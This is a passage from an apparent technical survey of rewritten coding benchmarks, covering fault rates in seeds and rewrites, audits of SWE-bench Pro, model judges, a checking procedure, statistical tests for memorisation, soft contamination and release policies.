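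The seeds have faults too, but a fault that stops a model on both versions cancels out in a matched comparison. If 5% of the seeds and 20% of the rewrites are impossible, the same strong model falls from about 81% to 68%. This drop comes from the difference in fault rates, so a builder should audit the seeds as strictly as the rewrites.

Real faults rarely make a task impossible to solve. Aggarwal and Hu flagged some SWE-bench Verified tasks as too demanding. On average, 31% of the top 30 submissions solved each of these tasks, compared with 88% for the other tasks. If such tasks made up 20% of a benchmark, the average score would be about 77% instead of 88%, though part of that drop would come from the flagged tasks being harder even without their faults.

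Faults are also more common among the hardest problems, as they were in UniCode. Aggarwal and Hu flagged 85% of the tasks that no top submission solved, compared with 5% of those that at least 90% of top submissions solved.

### Human-made benchmarks as a yardstick

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken. An automatic filter read the instructions, tests and model attempts for every task and flagged 286. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running code and inspecting the project, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4%. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and their judgments put the number at 249, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the other 445 tasks, so both counts may be too low.

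Models can still pass some broken tasks. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had already reached 80.3%, although a model that failed every broken task could score at most about 70%. Some broken tasks have weak tests, and others depend on a detail that a model can guess or remember.

Other audits of the same 731 tasks give very different figures, and a validity rate means little unless its author says what counts as a fault. Aggarwal and Hu flag 35% for overly demanding tests alone, while *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the unsolvable share at 15–24%. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 tasks (66%), but for 223 of these the only task-specific repair was to grading files, for example to stop the grader from running a whole project's tests. They removed 89 tasks (12%).

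The rates for rewritten problems look excellent by these standards, at 95% for DyCodeEval and up to 97.7% for BenchEvolver's rewrites of LiveCodeBench problems. But a short exercise leaves out much less than a bug report about a large project does. In addition, a language model judged the BenchEvolver problems, and it may have been more lenient than five engineers.

*Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) measures the effect of a common fault, tests that depend on names the problem statement never gives. The experiment used 68 SWE-bench Pro tasks in which the new code and the new tests share at least one such name. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 38 of them (55.9%) without hints. It solved 50 (73.5%) when given a declaration for each name, such as `get_best_parsable_locale(module, preferences=None)`, which included its inputs and the file it belongs in.

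The size of this gain is uncertain. Giving the names alone left the score at 37, and when the full declarations came with descriptions of what each item does, the score fell back to 39. Extra information shouldn't lower a model's score by 11 tasks. Each result comes from one attempt per task, so chance may explain much of the variation. Two weaker models also improved with the declarations, from 7 to 20 tasks and from 2 to 10, which strengthens the evidence that declarations help.

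Supplying the missing information can also give away the answer. The longer hint for the locale function includes the shell command to run and the exception to raise, which are a large part of the solution. Dan and colleagues' engineers used a sensible rule that the instruction must state any behaviour a hidden test checks, but not how the reference solution achieves it.

### What each check can and cannot catch

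| Check | Good at catching | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Two solutions from one model | Statements that the model reads differently each time | Mistakes that the model repeats |
| Brute-force solver | Errors in a fast algorithm on small inputs | Errors on large inputs, shared misreadings |
| Running the reference and seed solutions | Crashes, broken graders, near-copies of the seed | A wrong reference that produced the expected outputs |
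| Model judge | Unstated requirements, contradictions | Conventions visible only in the project's code |
| Reading strong models' failures | Correct programs that the tests reject | Wrong programs that the tests accept |
| Human reading | Confusing or misleading wording | Mistakes on unusual inputs |
| Human solving from the statement alone | Missing information | Other correct solutions that the tests reject |

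Agreement between two solutions is useful only to the extent that their mistakes are independent. Suppose a generator gets 10% of its reference solutions wrong. If its second attempts failed independently at the same rate, both solutions would be wrong on only 1% of problems and would seldom give the same wrong outputs. But if the model repeated half of its mistakes exactly, 5% of problems would pass the check with a wrong answer key. EvoEval's repair loop has this weakness, and *BenchEvolver* acknowledges that a solver from the same model may share numerical blind spots with the reference solution. A model from another company should share fewer, though it has probably learned from much of the same public code.

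A brute-force solver is better because it has to use a different method. For BenchEvolver's XOR version of "Copy Arrays", it can try every possible first number and check each position, which quickly confirms the answer of 1 for the four-number example. But with values up to a billion and 100,000 positions, it might need 10¹⁴ comparisons, so the large tests go unchecked. And if the solver and the reference solution are based on the same misunderstanding of the problem statement, comparing their answers won't reveal it.

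Running the code catches many practical faults, but a generated reference solution can be wrong and still pass tests whose expected outputs it produced. Such a pass shows only that the grader works and that the program gives the same answer twice. This is still worth checking, because in one *teleport* task the test environment lacked a required program, so the test framework skipped the test and the grader counted it as a failure. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), an audit of the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, also warns that a correct solution can fail if the reference barely fits within the memory limit.

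Added tests can reject correct code. In *Specification Grounding* (2026), the rate at which model-written tests did this fell from 33% to 0% when the model had to base them on the specification. *TestJack* (2026) looks for "witness" tests, which the reference solution passes and a previously accepted program fails. Such a test exposes a weak test suite only if the problem statement requires the behaviour it checks. Otherwise the statement is at fault, and adding the test would make the suite reject programs that satisfy the statement. Some of the patches that SWE-ABS rejected may therefore have been acceptable answers to the issue as written.

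Model judges are now good enough to help check whether problems are sound. Aggarwal and Hu gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol the specification and tests of each task, but not the project or the reference solution. The judges listed everything the tests required and tried to describe a reasonable solution that would fail them. A task counted as faulty only if both judges flagged it. On 206 tasks with known labels, this method caught 100 of 112 faulty tasks and wrongly flagged 4 of 94 sound ones.

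Claude alone did exactly as well as the pair, so adding GPT as a second judge did not improve the result in this test. GPT alone wrongly flagged 17 of the 94. A builder may still want two judges, because it is hard to know in advance which one will be more careful. The labelled tasks were clear cases (at least 90% of the top submissions had solved each sound one), so accuracy on doubtful tasks is unknown.

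Aggarwal and Hu then tested the flags by running code. Claude loosened the tests of the flagged tasks, and 61% of the 2,186 patches that had failed only those tests then passed. Loosening any test lets more patches through, so they also made Claude loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of patches passed. The difference supports the judges' flags, although a patch that passes a looser test can still be wrong, and Claude was also one of the judges.

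Examining strong models' failed attempts can reveal faults in the problems. Dan and colleagues first had an AI agent compare each task's instruction with its tests and reference solution, then had a model examine failed attempts by Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. The second step found possible faults in 39 tasks that the first had not flagged. In a task from *vuls*, agents followed the instruction and reported an application as `Sample.app`, but the test expected `Sample`. No system had solved this task, and all five solved it once the instruction mentioned removing `.app`.

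This method could favour the models whose failures guide the repairs, because people search less carefully for tests that wrongly reject other models' solutions. Claude Opus 5 does lead the repaired benchmark with 99.4%. But Kimi K3 played no part in the audit and scored 97.5%, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 95.5%, so any advantage is probably small.

People still need to check the tasks, but reading a task is a weaker check than solving it. Three engineers reviewed each task in SWE-bench Verified, and Aggarwal and Hu's judges still flagged 23% of the tasks. To check repaired instructions, Dan and colleagues had a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, write a solution from the new instruction. The repair was acceptable only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This is good evidence that the instruction contains enough information, though one engineer's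 success doesn't show that every correct solution would pass. The work is slow. 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the 200 flagged tasks, or about two hours per task. They also rejected the flags on 45 of those tasks, so a builder shouldn't delete every task a model flags.

### Choosing the generator and the reviewers

Using a smaller model to rewrite the problems can distort the test results. When Chen, Pusarla and Ray replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku in DyCodeEval, the share of rewrites consistent with the original problems fell from 95% to 83%. If no correct program could pass the inconsistent problems, a model that solves 85% of sound ones would score about 81% on Sonnet's rewrites and 71% on Haiku's, even though its memory of the original problems was the same.

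The two rates are less exact than they look. Chen, Pusarla and Ray don't say how many problems the rates are based on. Haiku presumably also replaced Sonnet as the validator, so it may have written worse problems, missed more faults, or both. In a separate check of 60 pairs, two graduate students initially disagreed about three, or 5%, which is as large as the fault rate reported for Sonnet.

A strong generator may also write problems that favour itself. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found this bias in machine translation, where each model came first on the benchmark it had written and graded, contrary to the ranking that the other models agreed on. Both the writing and the grading contributed. A coding benchmark grades answers by running programs instead of asking the generator, which removes most of the grading bias. The generator could still find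 its own problem statements easier to understand because they match its style and habits.

*Silencer* (2025) also found self-favouring in mathematics and language understanding, but some models did consistently worse than expected on model-generated benchmarks. The evidence from coding is also mixed. GPT-4, which wrote EvoEval, trailed GPT-4-Turbo on HumanEval but overtook it on three of EvoEval's sets. In BenchEvolver, every generator scored lower on its own rewrites than on the seeds, so the rewrites were not easier for the models that wrote them. Those models could still have had a smaller advantage over other models.

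LiveCodeBench-Plus gives a closer comparison because Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote all its hard rewrites. Gemini's score fell about five points more than that of GPT-5.5, which had done about as well on the seed problems. This is evidence against self-favouring. But Gemini's score fell about five points less than that of GPT-5.4, which may be the fairer comparison because GPT-5.4 and Gemini were both on the panel that selected the problems. GPT-5.4's larger drop could instead mean that it is weaker at difficult problems.

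A crossed test can separate ability from favouritism. Two models from different companies, A and B, each rewrite the same seeds, and both attempt both sets. If *s*(A, B) is A's score on B's problems, the combined home advantage is

$$[s(A,A)-s(B,A)]-[s(A,B)-s(B,B)]$$

Suppose A leads by 60% to 52% on its own problems and trails by 55% to 57% on B's. The difference between A's margins on the two sets is 8 − (−2) = 10 points, or an average advantage of five points for each model on its own set. If A led by eight points on both sets, the difference would be zero and A would simply be the better model. A harder set doesn't bias the result as long as it lowers both models' scores by the same number of points.

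A benchmark builder who can use only one generator should choose a strong model and avoid using the resulting problems to rank that model's family against others. The brute-force solver and at least one judge should come from a different model family, so that they are less likely to repeat the generator's misreadings of a problem.

### A checking procedure

1. Audit the seeds first and drop any that are faulty. For each rewrite, record the seed and the exact requirement that should change or stay the same.
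2. Run the reference solution several times, well within the time and memory limits, and confirm that an empty program fails. Then run the seed's solution on the new tests. It should fail after a solution-changing rewrite and pass after a solution-preserving one.
3. Have a model from another family write a slow, simple solver from the statement alone. Compare it with the reference on many small inputs, including unusual ones, and settle each disagreement by reading the statement. Automatic rewording may just make the problem easier.
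4. Give two model judges the statement and tests without the reference solution. For every requirement in the tests, they should quote the words that settle it. Where there are none, add the requirement to the statement or remove the test.
5. Write plausible wrong programs, for example by changing a limit or leaving out one condition of the reference. If one passes, add a test that rejects it, provided that the statement requires the behaviour.
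6. Have several strong models attempt the problems, preferably models that the benchmark won't rank. Inspect every problem that all of them fail, and some of the programs that pass.
7. Have people solve a random sample from the statement alone, without seeing the seed or the reference. They should also examine every problem that no model has solved, but those problems don't belong in the estimate of the fault rate unless they are in the random sample.
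8. Publish the fault rate in the random sample with its margin of error. Three faulty problems in a sample of 60 give a rate of 5%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 14%. At 14%, impossible problems alone would cost a model that solves 85% of sound ones about 12 points.

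## Deciding whether a drop shows memorisation

Even when the rewritten problems are sound, scores can fall for reasons other than memorisation. *RepoReasoner* (2026), which tests how well models follow code across a repository, reports that every model did worse on rewritten programs with different inputs and outputs, and takes this as confirmation that memorisation contributes to the models' success. But every model would also do worse if the rewritten programs were harder. In the paper's example, models correctly follow a function that checks the properties of a dictionary, but struggle when the rewritten version contains invalid attributes. This may be because noticing an error is harder than following valid input.

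The table lists seven explanations for a drop, with an observation that would help to tell each one from the others.

| Explanation | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Recall of answers | A larger drop on old problems than on equally hard new ones, or failed programs that pass the seed's tests |
| Overfitting to the benchmark's style | An equal drop on new problems in the same style, but none on problems that started in another style |
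| Sensitivity to wording | Scores that rise and fall across several equally clear rewordings of one problem |
| Greater difficulty | A similar drop for people, and for models trained before the seeds appeared |
| Defects | A drop that shrinks once someone removes the faulty problems |
| Selection | Seed scores that fall, or rewrite scores that rise, when the same models try again |
| Chance | A drop that disappears with new attempts or a second set of problems |

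Several of these causes can act at once. Checking each one separately is slow, and some of the checks need people or much older models. A fresh-problem control accounts for most of the causes together.

### Subtracting the drop on fresh problems

The control applies the same rewrite to problems published after the model's training data end. The model can't have memorised those problems, so any drop on them must have another cause. Subtracting it from the drop on the old problems gives an estimate of the effect of recall:

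$$D = (S_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{old}}) - (S_{\text{fresh}} - R_{\text{fresh}})$$

Here *S* is the model's score on the seeds and *R* its score on the rewrites. Suppose a model gets these results:

| Problems | Seeds | Rewrites | Drop |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Old | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Fresh | 70% | 60% | 10 points |

The estimated effect of memorisation is 10 points. A tester who had only the first row might have attributed the whole 20-point drop to memorisation. If the fresh problems share the benchmark's style, the subtraction also removes the effect of overfitting to that style.

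In this example the two rewritten scores are equal, as they should be if the two groups are equally hard and the rewrite removes the whole benefit of recall. A large gap between them suggests that at least one of these conditions doesn't hold.

The calculation assumes that, without recall, rewriting would lower both groups' scores by the same number of points, which is doubtful when one group is harder. Suppose the old problems go from 80% to 60% and the fresh ones from 40% to 30%. The difference between the drops is 10 points, but each group has lost a quarter of its successes, so comparing proportional drops gives a difference of zero. Neither answer is obviously right, so it is better to choose fresh problems that are as hard as the old ones. Difficulty is more safely judged by human ratings or the scores of an older model that predates both groups than by the tested model's own seed scores,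 which recall may have raised.

Scores near either end of the scale also distort the result. When Chen and colleagues disguised whole repositories, only 19 of 110 tasks were solved in the control, which left little room for a drop. A model that could solve 97% of the old problems without having seen them can gain at most three points from recall, so *D* will be close to zero however much the model remembers. The leading models are probably in this position on HumanEval.

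Both groups also need the same generator, the same checks and the same rule for choosing seeds. If 15% of the old rewrites were impossible but only 5% of the fresh ones were, a model that solves 70% of solvable problems would show a drop 7 points larger on the old group, even if it had memorised nothing. If a builder keeps only old seeds that strong models have solved, the fresh seeds must pass the same filter. Otherwise, only the old group's score will fall back towards its usual level after rewriting.

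### How large a drop chance can produce

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the problems in a benchmark as a sample from all the problems that it could have contained. If a model solves a share *p* of *n* problems, the standard error of its score is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side. For a score of 50% on 100 problems, the standard error is 5 points and the interval runs from about 40% to 60%.

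Many comparisons between old and new problems use groups of about this size. *DSEffi-Bench* (2026), a set of data-science tasks from Stack Overflow, compares 904 tasks from before June 2024 with 96 later ones. GPT-5.4 passed 67.6% of the older tasks and 60.4% of the newer ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 59.3% and 63.5%. With only 96 newer tasks, both differences are within the margin of error, and the paper rightly treats the comparison as a sensitivity check. The models date from 2026, so they may also have trained on the newer questions.

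Two separate groups of 100 problems need to differ by about 14 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation for scores around 50%. A matched comparison can detect smaller drops. An easy seed usually has a fairly easy rewrite, so much of the variation between problems cancels out. With *b* pairs in which the model solves only the seed and *c* in which it solves only the rewrite, the standard error of the drop is

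$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}$$

In the earlier example, the model solves 75 of 100 seeds and 57 of their rewrites, with *b* = 25 and *c* = 7. Its drop is 18 points, with a margin of error of 10.5. A tester who ignored the pairing would get a margin of 12.9. If *b* were 20 and *c* were 2, the totals would be the same but the margin would be only 8.5.

When few pairs change, a sign test is more suitable. It gives the probability that fair coin flips would split the changed pairs at least as unevenly as observed. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an experiment on whether a small coding agent does better with reminders of its last finding. Over the first 48 tasks, the agent solved five only with reminders and one only without them. Coin flips would produce a split at least that uneven 22% of the time. The agent's score also differed by 6.3 points between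 two runs with the same setup and no reminders. On 50 further tasks the result reversed, and the agent solved one task only with reminders and six only without them.

That experiment shows the effects of two kinds of chance, which problems happen to be in the benchmark and which answer the model happens to give. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measures them separately. For two typical models scoring about 50% on HumanEval, a difference must be at least 11 points to be significant at the 5% level in an unpaired test, 8 in a paired test, and only 2 to 4 in a paired test that averages many attempts per problem. Wang found that variation in the answers usually adds more noise to a paired comparison than the choice of problems does, so running the same problems several more times is a simple way to get a clearer result.

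Miller calculates that, if a model's chances of solving the problems are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, making two attempts at each problem cuts the variance of a single score by a third, and making four cuts it by half. More attempts can never remove more than two-thirds of the variance, because the rest comes from the choice of problems.

EvoEval and SchrodingerRepo both turned off random sampling, but this doesn't replace averaging over repeated attempts. Without sampling, one model's 60% chance of solving a problem may become 100%, and another's 40% chance may become zero. Miller gives an example in which this triples the part of the variance that extra attempts can't remove.

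Several rewrites of one seed also give less information than the same number of unrelated problems. If a test has five rewrites of each of 20 seeds, and a model always solves all five or none, the 100 problems give only 20 independent results, and the margin of error at 50% is 22 points instead of 10. Miller found this effect in MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages. Treating the 2,500 items as unrelated gave a standard error of 0.86 points, but grouping them by question raised it to 1.62. A simple remedy is to estimate the error by repeatedly drawing whole seeds at random, each with all its rewrites, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does with paraphrased questions.

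Claims that rewriting changed a ranking need particular care. As a rule of thumb, Wang found that the paired difference between two models has about the same standard error as one model's score. Two models near 60% on 100 problems must therefore be almost 10 points apart for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. In EvoEval, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus tied on HumanEval, but GPT-4 led by 13 points on the creative set and Claude led by 5 on the subtle one. Because the original tie is also uncertain, the gap has to change by roughly 11 points on the creative set and 10 on the subtle set, so only GPT-4's lead is large enough. The number of possible comparisons also weakens this evidence. EvoEval tested 51 models, which form 1,275 pairs, and about 64 of those pairs would pass a 5% test by chance if rewriting had no effect on the ranking.

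The difference between two drops is even less precise, because it contains the errors of both. In the invented example with an effect of 10 points, suppose each group has 100 problems. If *b* and *c* are 26 and 6 for the old problems, and 18 and 8 for the fresh ones, the margin of error is ±14 points, so the experiment couldn't distinguish a real 10-point effect from no effect. Each group would need about 415 problems for an 80% chance of detecting it.

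Xue and colleagues' results on rewritten LiveCodeBench problems provide real scores for this calculation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 12.3 points on the older problems and gained 1.7 on the newer ones, so *D* is 14.0. Gemini 3 Flash lost 8.6 and 6.5 points respectively, so its *D* is 2.1. Xue and colleagues give no margins of error, but Wang's rule gives rough ones if it also holds for two versions of a problem. Claude's margin is about 4 points if its five programs for each problem (one per language) succeed or fail independently, and about 10 if they always succeed or fail together.

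Claude's difference is larger than either margin, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The results for each language support this. Claude lost between 10.2 and 15.0 points on the older problems in all five languages, while its changes on the newer ones ranged from a loss of 1.9 to a gain of 5.0. Gemini's difference of 2.1 points could easily be due to chance, though the true effect of recall could also be larger.

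### When a contaminated model passes the rewrite

A steady score doesn't prove that a model hasn't seen the problems. The model may have trained on equivalents of a problem and learned enough from them to solve any version of it.

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this with HumanEval in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*. They changed the style, names and implementation of its programs while keeping what the programs do, and also translated them into five other programming languages. They then trained two sizes of the open model CodeLlama on these versions and tested both models on the original problems.

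| Training data | CodeLlama 7B | CodeLlama 13B |
|---|---:|---:|
| No further training | 32.9% | 36.0% |
| Translations into C | 45.7% | 48.2% |
| Translations into all five languages | 59.8% | 67.1% |
| Rephrased Python | 67.7% | 81.1% |
| Original problems | 100% | 100% |

After training on rephrased Python problems, both models scored higher than the 67.0% that Yang and colleagues give for GPT-4. A search for shared runs of words doesn't catch such rephrased copies. The small models that Chen, Pusarla and Ray contaminated for DyCodeEval gained nothing on rewritten problems, perhaps because giving a problem a new story changes it more than altering its names and phrasing. So whether a model can use what it has memorised depends on both how it was trained and how the problem was rewritten.

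Rephrased benchmark problems can end up in training data without anyone cheating. Yang and colleagues found that 12.8% of HumanEval had rephrased equivalents in CodeAlpaca, a training set generated by GPT-3.5. They also found that 8–18% of the benchmark overlapped with two widely used collections of training text.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched much more widely. They use "soft contamination" to mean training on any example from which a model could learn enough to solve the test problem, including an example of a more general task. For example, an MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens nested lists, and the training data contain a quite differently written function that does the same.

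The team could examine the training data of Olmo 3 because its developers publish it. They converted a 1% sample of the pretraining text and all the later training data, about 260 gigabytes in total, into embeddings. For each benchmark problem, they found the nearest training examples and had a Gemini model judge whether each was equivalent to the problem. Every MBPP problem had at least one equivalent, as did 75.9% of the Codeforces problems. The filters that developers have described would have removed very few of these equivalent examples. All the tested methods together caught 10.87% of the equivalent pairs for Codeforces and 0.57% for MBPP.

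The MBPP result is fairly reliable, because about 40% of the closest matches were equivalents. The Codeforces figure is less reliable, because the judge examined up to 500 candidates per problem. With that many candidates, a false-positive rate of 0.3% would give about three-quarters of the problems at least one false equivalent. In a manual check, the judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of non-equivalent pairs, although a second model then reviewed the pairs it had flagged. Counting only the closest match gives a more reliable figure of 28.4% of Codeforces problems with an equivalent. The search also missed most of the pretraining text, so the true share could be higher.

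The team then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on material related to half of a set of MBPP problems and tested it on both halves. They also tested it on HumanEval to check whether any gain carried over to another benchmark.

| Training material | MBPP, half used for training | MBPP, other half | HumanEval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No further training | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
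| Equivalents | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
| Similar text, not equivalent | – | 48.8% | 53.1% |

Training on exact copies mainly improved scores on the copied problems. Training on equivalents improved scores on the other half of the problems almost as much as on the half they matched, with a gap of only 1.5 points. A fresh-problem control could therefore miss the effect of equivalents. If training on them improves scores on new problems of the same kind as much as on old ones, the two drops will be similar and *D* will be close to zero.

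But these gains may be real. The model trained on equivalents learned from worked answers written by Claude Opus 4.5, and it improved even more on HumanEval than on MBPP, so it may have become better at short Python exercises generally. The gains on MBPP are also uncertain, since each score has a standard error of more than 3 points.

Spiesberger and colleagues tested the effect of a realistic amount of contamination using MuSR, a reasoning benchmark with no programming. They trained three models on 10,000 examples, including 500 equivalents of problems in one half of MuSR. There were four equivalents per problem, a rate they had estimated from MBPP. Scores on the other half were 10 to 11 points higher than after training on clean data. However, they found no natural equivalents of MuSR in the data they searched, whereas 5% of the experiment's training set resembled it. For Olmo 3, part of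 the difference came from a fall in the clean model's score during training, from 57.4% to 51.0%. The experiment makes a large effect on coding scores plausible, but it did not measure coding scores.

Testers can catch some of these models by using new problems instead of reworded ones. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) defines contamination by its effect, as a score that is too high given what the model can do elsewhere. The method runs a set of reference models on the original benchmark and a comparison benchmark to estimate how scores on the two normally correspond. Suppose a model scores 72% on the original and 60% on the comparison benchmark. If reference models that score 60% on the comparison benchmark usually score 37% on the original, the estimated excess is 35 points. This corrects for any difference in difficulty between the two benchmarks.

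Dekoninck and colleagues tried the method on 61 models that they had contaminated with mathematics, science and general-knowledge benchmarks. Reworded questions exposed 41 of the 46 models that had trained on the originals. New questions in the same style exposed 60 of the 61 models, including those that had trained on rephrased versions. In a detailed analysis of one mathematics benchmark, the models that the rewording test missed had mostly trained on rephrased questions or trained on the originals only once, which is probably closer to accidental contamination.

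The rewording test found no contamination among the 20 reference models from established developers, but the test with new questions found five cases, with excesses of about 3 to 8 points. Like DyCodeEval's outlier test, the method can't detect an advantage that all the models share.

### Which rewrites resist contamination

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, compared 20 ways of rewriting a benchmark, using five benchmarks that don't involve programming. They started with ten open models in which three detection methods had found no contamination, then contaminated each model in two ways. For mild contamination, they trained the model for one pass on the benchmark mixed with 20,000 other examples. For intensive contamination, they trained it for three passes on the benchmark alone.

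They argue that the size of a drop is a poor measure of a remedy, since nobody knows how large it should be without the clean model's score. Matching that score isn't enough either. A clean model might solve questions 1 and 2 on the original benchmark, and a contaminated one might solve questions 4 and 5 on the rewrite, for identical totals. Sun and colleagues therefore compare results question by question. Fidelity is the share of questions on which a clean model gets the same result, right or wrong, before and after the rewrite. In terms of changed pairs, it is

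$$\text{fidelity} = 1-\frac{b+c}{n}$$

Resistance is the share of rewritten questions on which the clean and contaminated versions of a model get the same result. The table shows some of the averages for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, under mild contamination.

| Rewrite | Fidelity | Resistance |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 1.000 | 0.882 |
| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 |
| Translation into Chinese and back | 0.872 | 0.886 |
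| Six changes to wording, context and choices | 0.686 | 0.901 |
| New question about applying a concept | 0.658 | 0.942 |
| New question about analysing a concept | 0.666 | 0.970 |

Synonyms gave almost no protection, reducing the share of results altered by contamination only from 11.8% to 11.2%. None of the 16 rewrites meant to preserve the questions' meaning was significantly more resistant to contamination than the unchanged benchmark on all five tests. The four rewrites that created new questions were significantly more resistant on both benchmarks where the team tried them, but they also changed an uncontaminated model's result on about a third of the MMLU questions.

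Low fidelity can come from errors, as when one rewrite turned "At what age can you vote?" into a question about the United States, which made the original answer wrong. But a rewrite that deliberately asks for something different will also have low fidelity, even if every new question is sound. For a builder testing recall, a low figure mainly means that the rewrite needs a fresh-problem control.

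High fidelity and resistance scores can also mislead, because both measures count two failures as agreement. On RepliQA, a set of questions about fictional entities, translation into Chinese scored 0.962 for fidelity and 0.966 for resistance. Both scores would be high if a clean model failed nearly every question in both languages and a contaminated one couldn't use its memorised English answers in Chinese, but such a test measures very little. The results may also differ for code, where the model has to recall a whole program rather than a letter or a short answer.

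### Old benchmarks with little sign of recall

A benchmark's age and fame alone are weak evidence that its scores depend on recall. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) tested eight open coding models on 19 datasets, including two that researchers often suspect of having leaked: CVEFixes, which contains repairs of publicly catalogued security flaws, and Defects4J, which has 854 bugs from real Java projects.

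Djiré and colleagues define a model's memorisation advantage as the difference between its performance on material it was trained on and on similar material it wasn't. They rarely knew what a model had been trained on, so they measured how sensitive its performance was to small changes in a problem. They made progressively stronger changes to each problem, paraphrasing descriptions or giving variables random names. The model answered three times at each level of change, and its sensitivity score was the largest fall in average performance from one level to the next.

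CVEFixes scored below 0.1 for every model, while most of the other security datasets scored between 0.4 and 0.8. Defects4J scored 0.2 to 0.4, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 for other bug-repair datasets. Djiré and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned general patterns from these bugs instead of memorising particular fixes.

StarCoder's results provide a partial check on the method, because its training data are known to include APPS, a collection of programming problems. StarCoder scored about 0.8 on APPS, far higher than the other models, so the method seems to have detected real exposure. But the paper also lists CodeContest among StarCoder's training data, and StarCoder did not score similarly high on that benchmark. A low score therefore doesn't show that a model never saw the problems.

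A score can also be low because the model does badly on every version and has little performance to lose. Djiré and colleagues point out that a model may have seen some code so often that it recognises slightly altered copies, and they changed code only by renaming variables. A high score may mean that the model doesn't know enough to handle the altered problem. Taking the largest of several noisy drops will also produce a positive score even when the changes have no effect. The low scores for CVEFixes and Defects4J are a reason not to assume that recall explains a good result on them, but they don't rule out memorisation of either dataset.

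More direct tests on recent models also give mixed results. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compared models' recall of the benchmark's code with their recall of other old code from the same repositories. It could not use fresh problems as a control because only one of its 4,404 requests was newer than the earliest training cutoff it considered. Models saw the first 40% of a block of changed code and had to continue it. Claude Fable 5 reproduced 15.1% of the benchmark's blocks almost word for word, and 14.5% of the other blocks from before its cutoff. It clearly remembered some of the code, but there was no sign that it had learned the benchmark in particular. No model with at least ten memorised repositories passed the tasks from those repositories measurably more often, although the test could have missed a small advantage.

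*E2E-SWE* (2026) looks for recall in the programs that models submit. Each task is to build a whole codebase from a specification, and the paper measures the share of twelve-token sequences in the new code that also occur in the original project. For Claude Fable 5, that share exceeded 50% on 30 of 186 tasks and 75% on 13. The highest was 98.38%, which is hard to explain without recall. Yet a large overlap by no means guaranteed a pass. This may be partly because the share is calculated over the code the model wrote. A model that recalled one file perfectly and left out the rest would have an overlap of 100% and still fail.

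## Publishing, reusing and renewing a rewritten benchmark

Once the makers of a rewritten benchmark publish its problems and solutions online, developers can train on them, deliberately or by accident, just as they can with the seed problems.

### How a released set ages

Benchmark problems can enter training data without anyone copying the benchmark. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a technical report from Nvidia, describes a search for 30 benchmarks in the data for the later stages of a model's training. Much of that data is synthetic and can contain paraphrased or translated benchmark questions. The team removed 20,671 samples, which were only 0.09% of the data but matched 1,808 benchmark questions (6.0%) from 22 of the 30 benchmarks. Some contamination probably remains, because in tests on deliberately contaminated samples the judge model detected 87.5% of one group and 79.1%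 of another. Developers can also search only for benchmarks they know about, so they may miss a set of rewrites released a month earlier.

Scores can also rise without a leak. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a study of how well benchmarks measure what they claim to, compares heavy use of a benchmark to repeated use of a validation set. Developers keep the techniques that raise the score, so their methods gradually fit that benchmark. Scores also rise because models improve. OpenAI reports that pass rates on the public SWE-bench Pro tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but those two figures don't show how much of the rise came from better models and how much from exposure to the benchmark.

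### Fixed, private or regenerated problems

| Release policy | Comparing models over time | Main expense | Who can check the problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed public set | Easy, until newer models have trained on it | One round of writing and review | Anyone |
| Private set | Easy, while the set stays private | Running the tests for everyone else | The owner and invited reviewers |
| New variants each time | Requires new runs of older models | Review of every batch | Anyone, if the owner publishes each batch |

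A fixed set works best when contamination affects both sides of a comparison equally. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of coding agents, recommends static benchmarks for comparing methods and regularly updated ones for judging the newest models. Two agent programs that use the same model can draw on the same memorised material, so the difference between their scores mostly reflects the programs, but this doesn't hold when comparing two models from different years.

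Other builders keep the questions private. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, has a public leaderboard but releases only sample questions. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, point out that private testing can limit how often people test their models and that its cost puts open-source developers at a disadvantage. Private testing may not even keep the questions secret, because testing a model through a company's online service sends the questions to that company. If the generator of a rewritten benchmark is a commercial model, its provider receives every statement, solution and test before any model is evaluated.

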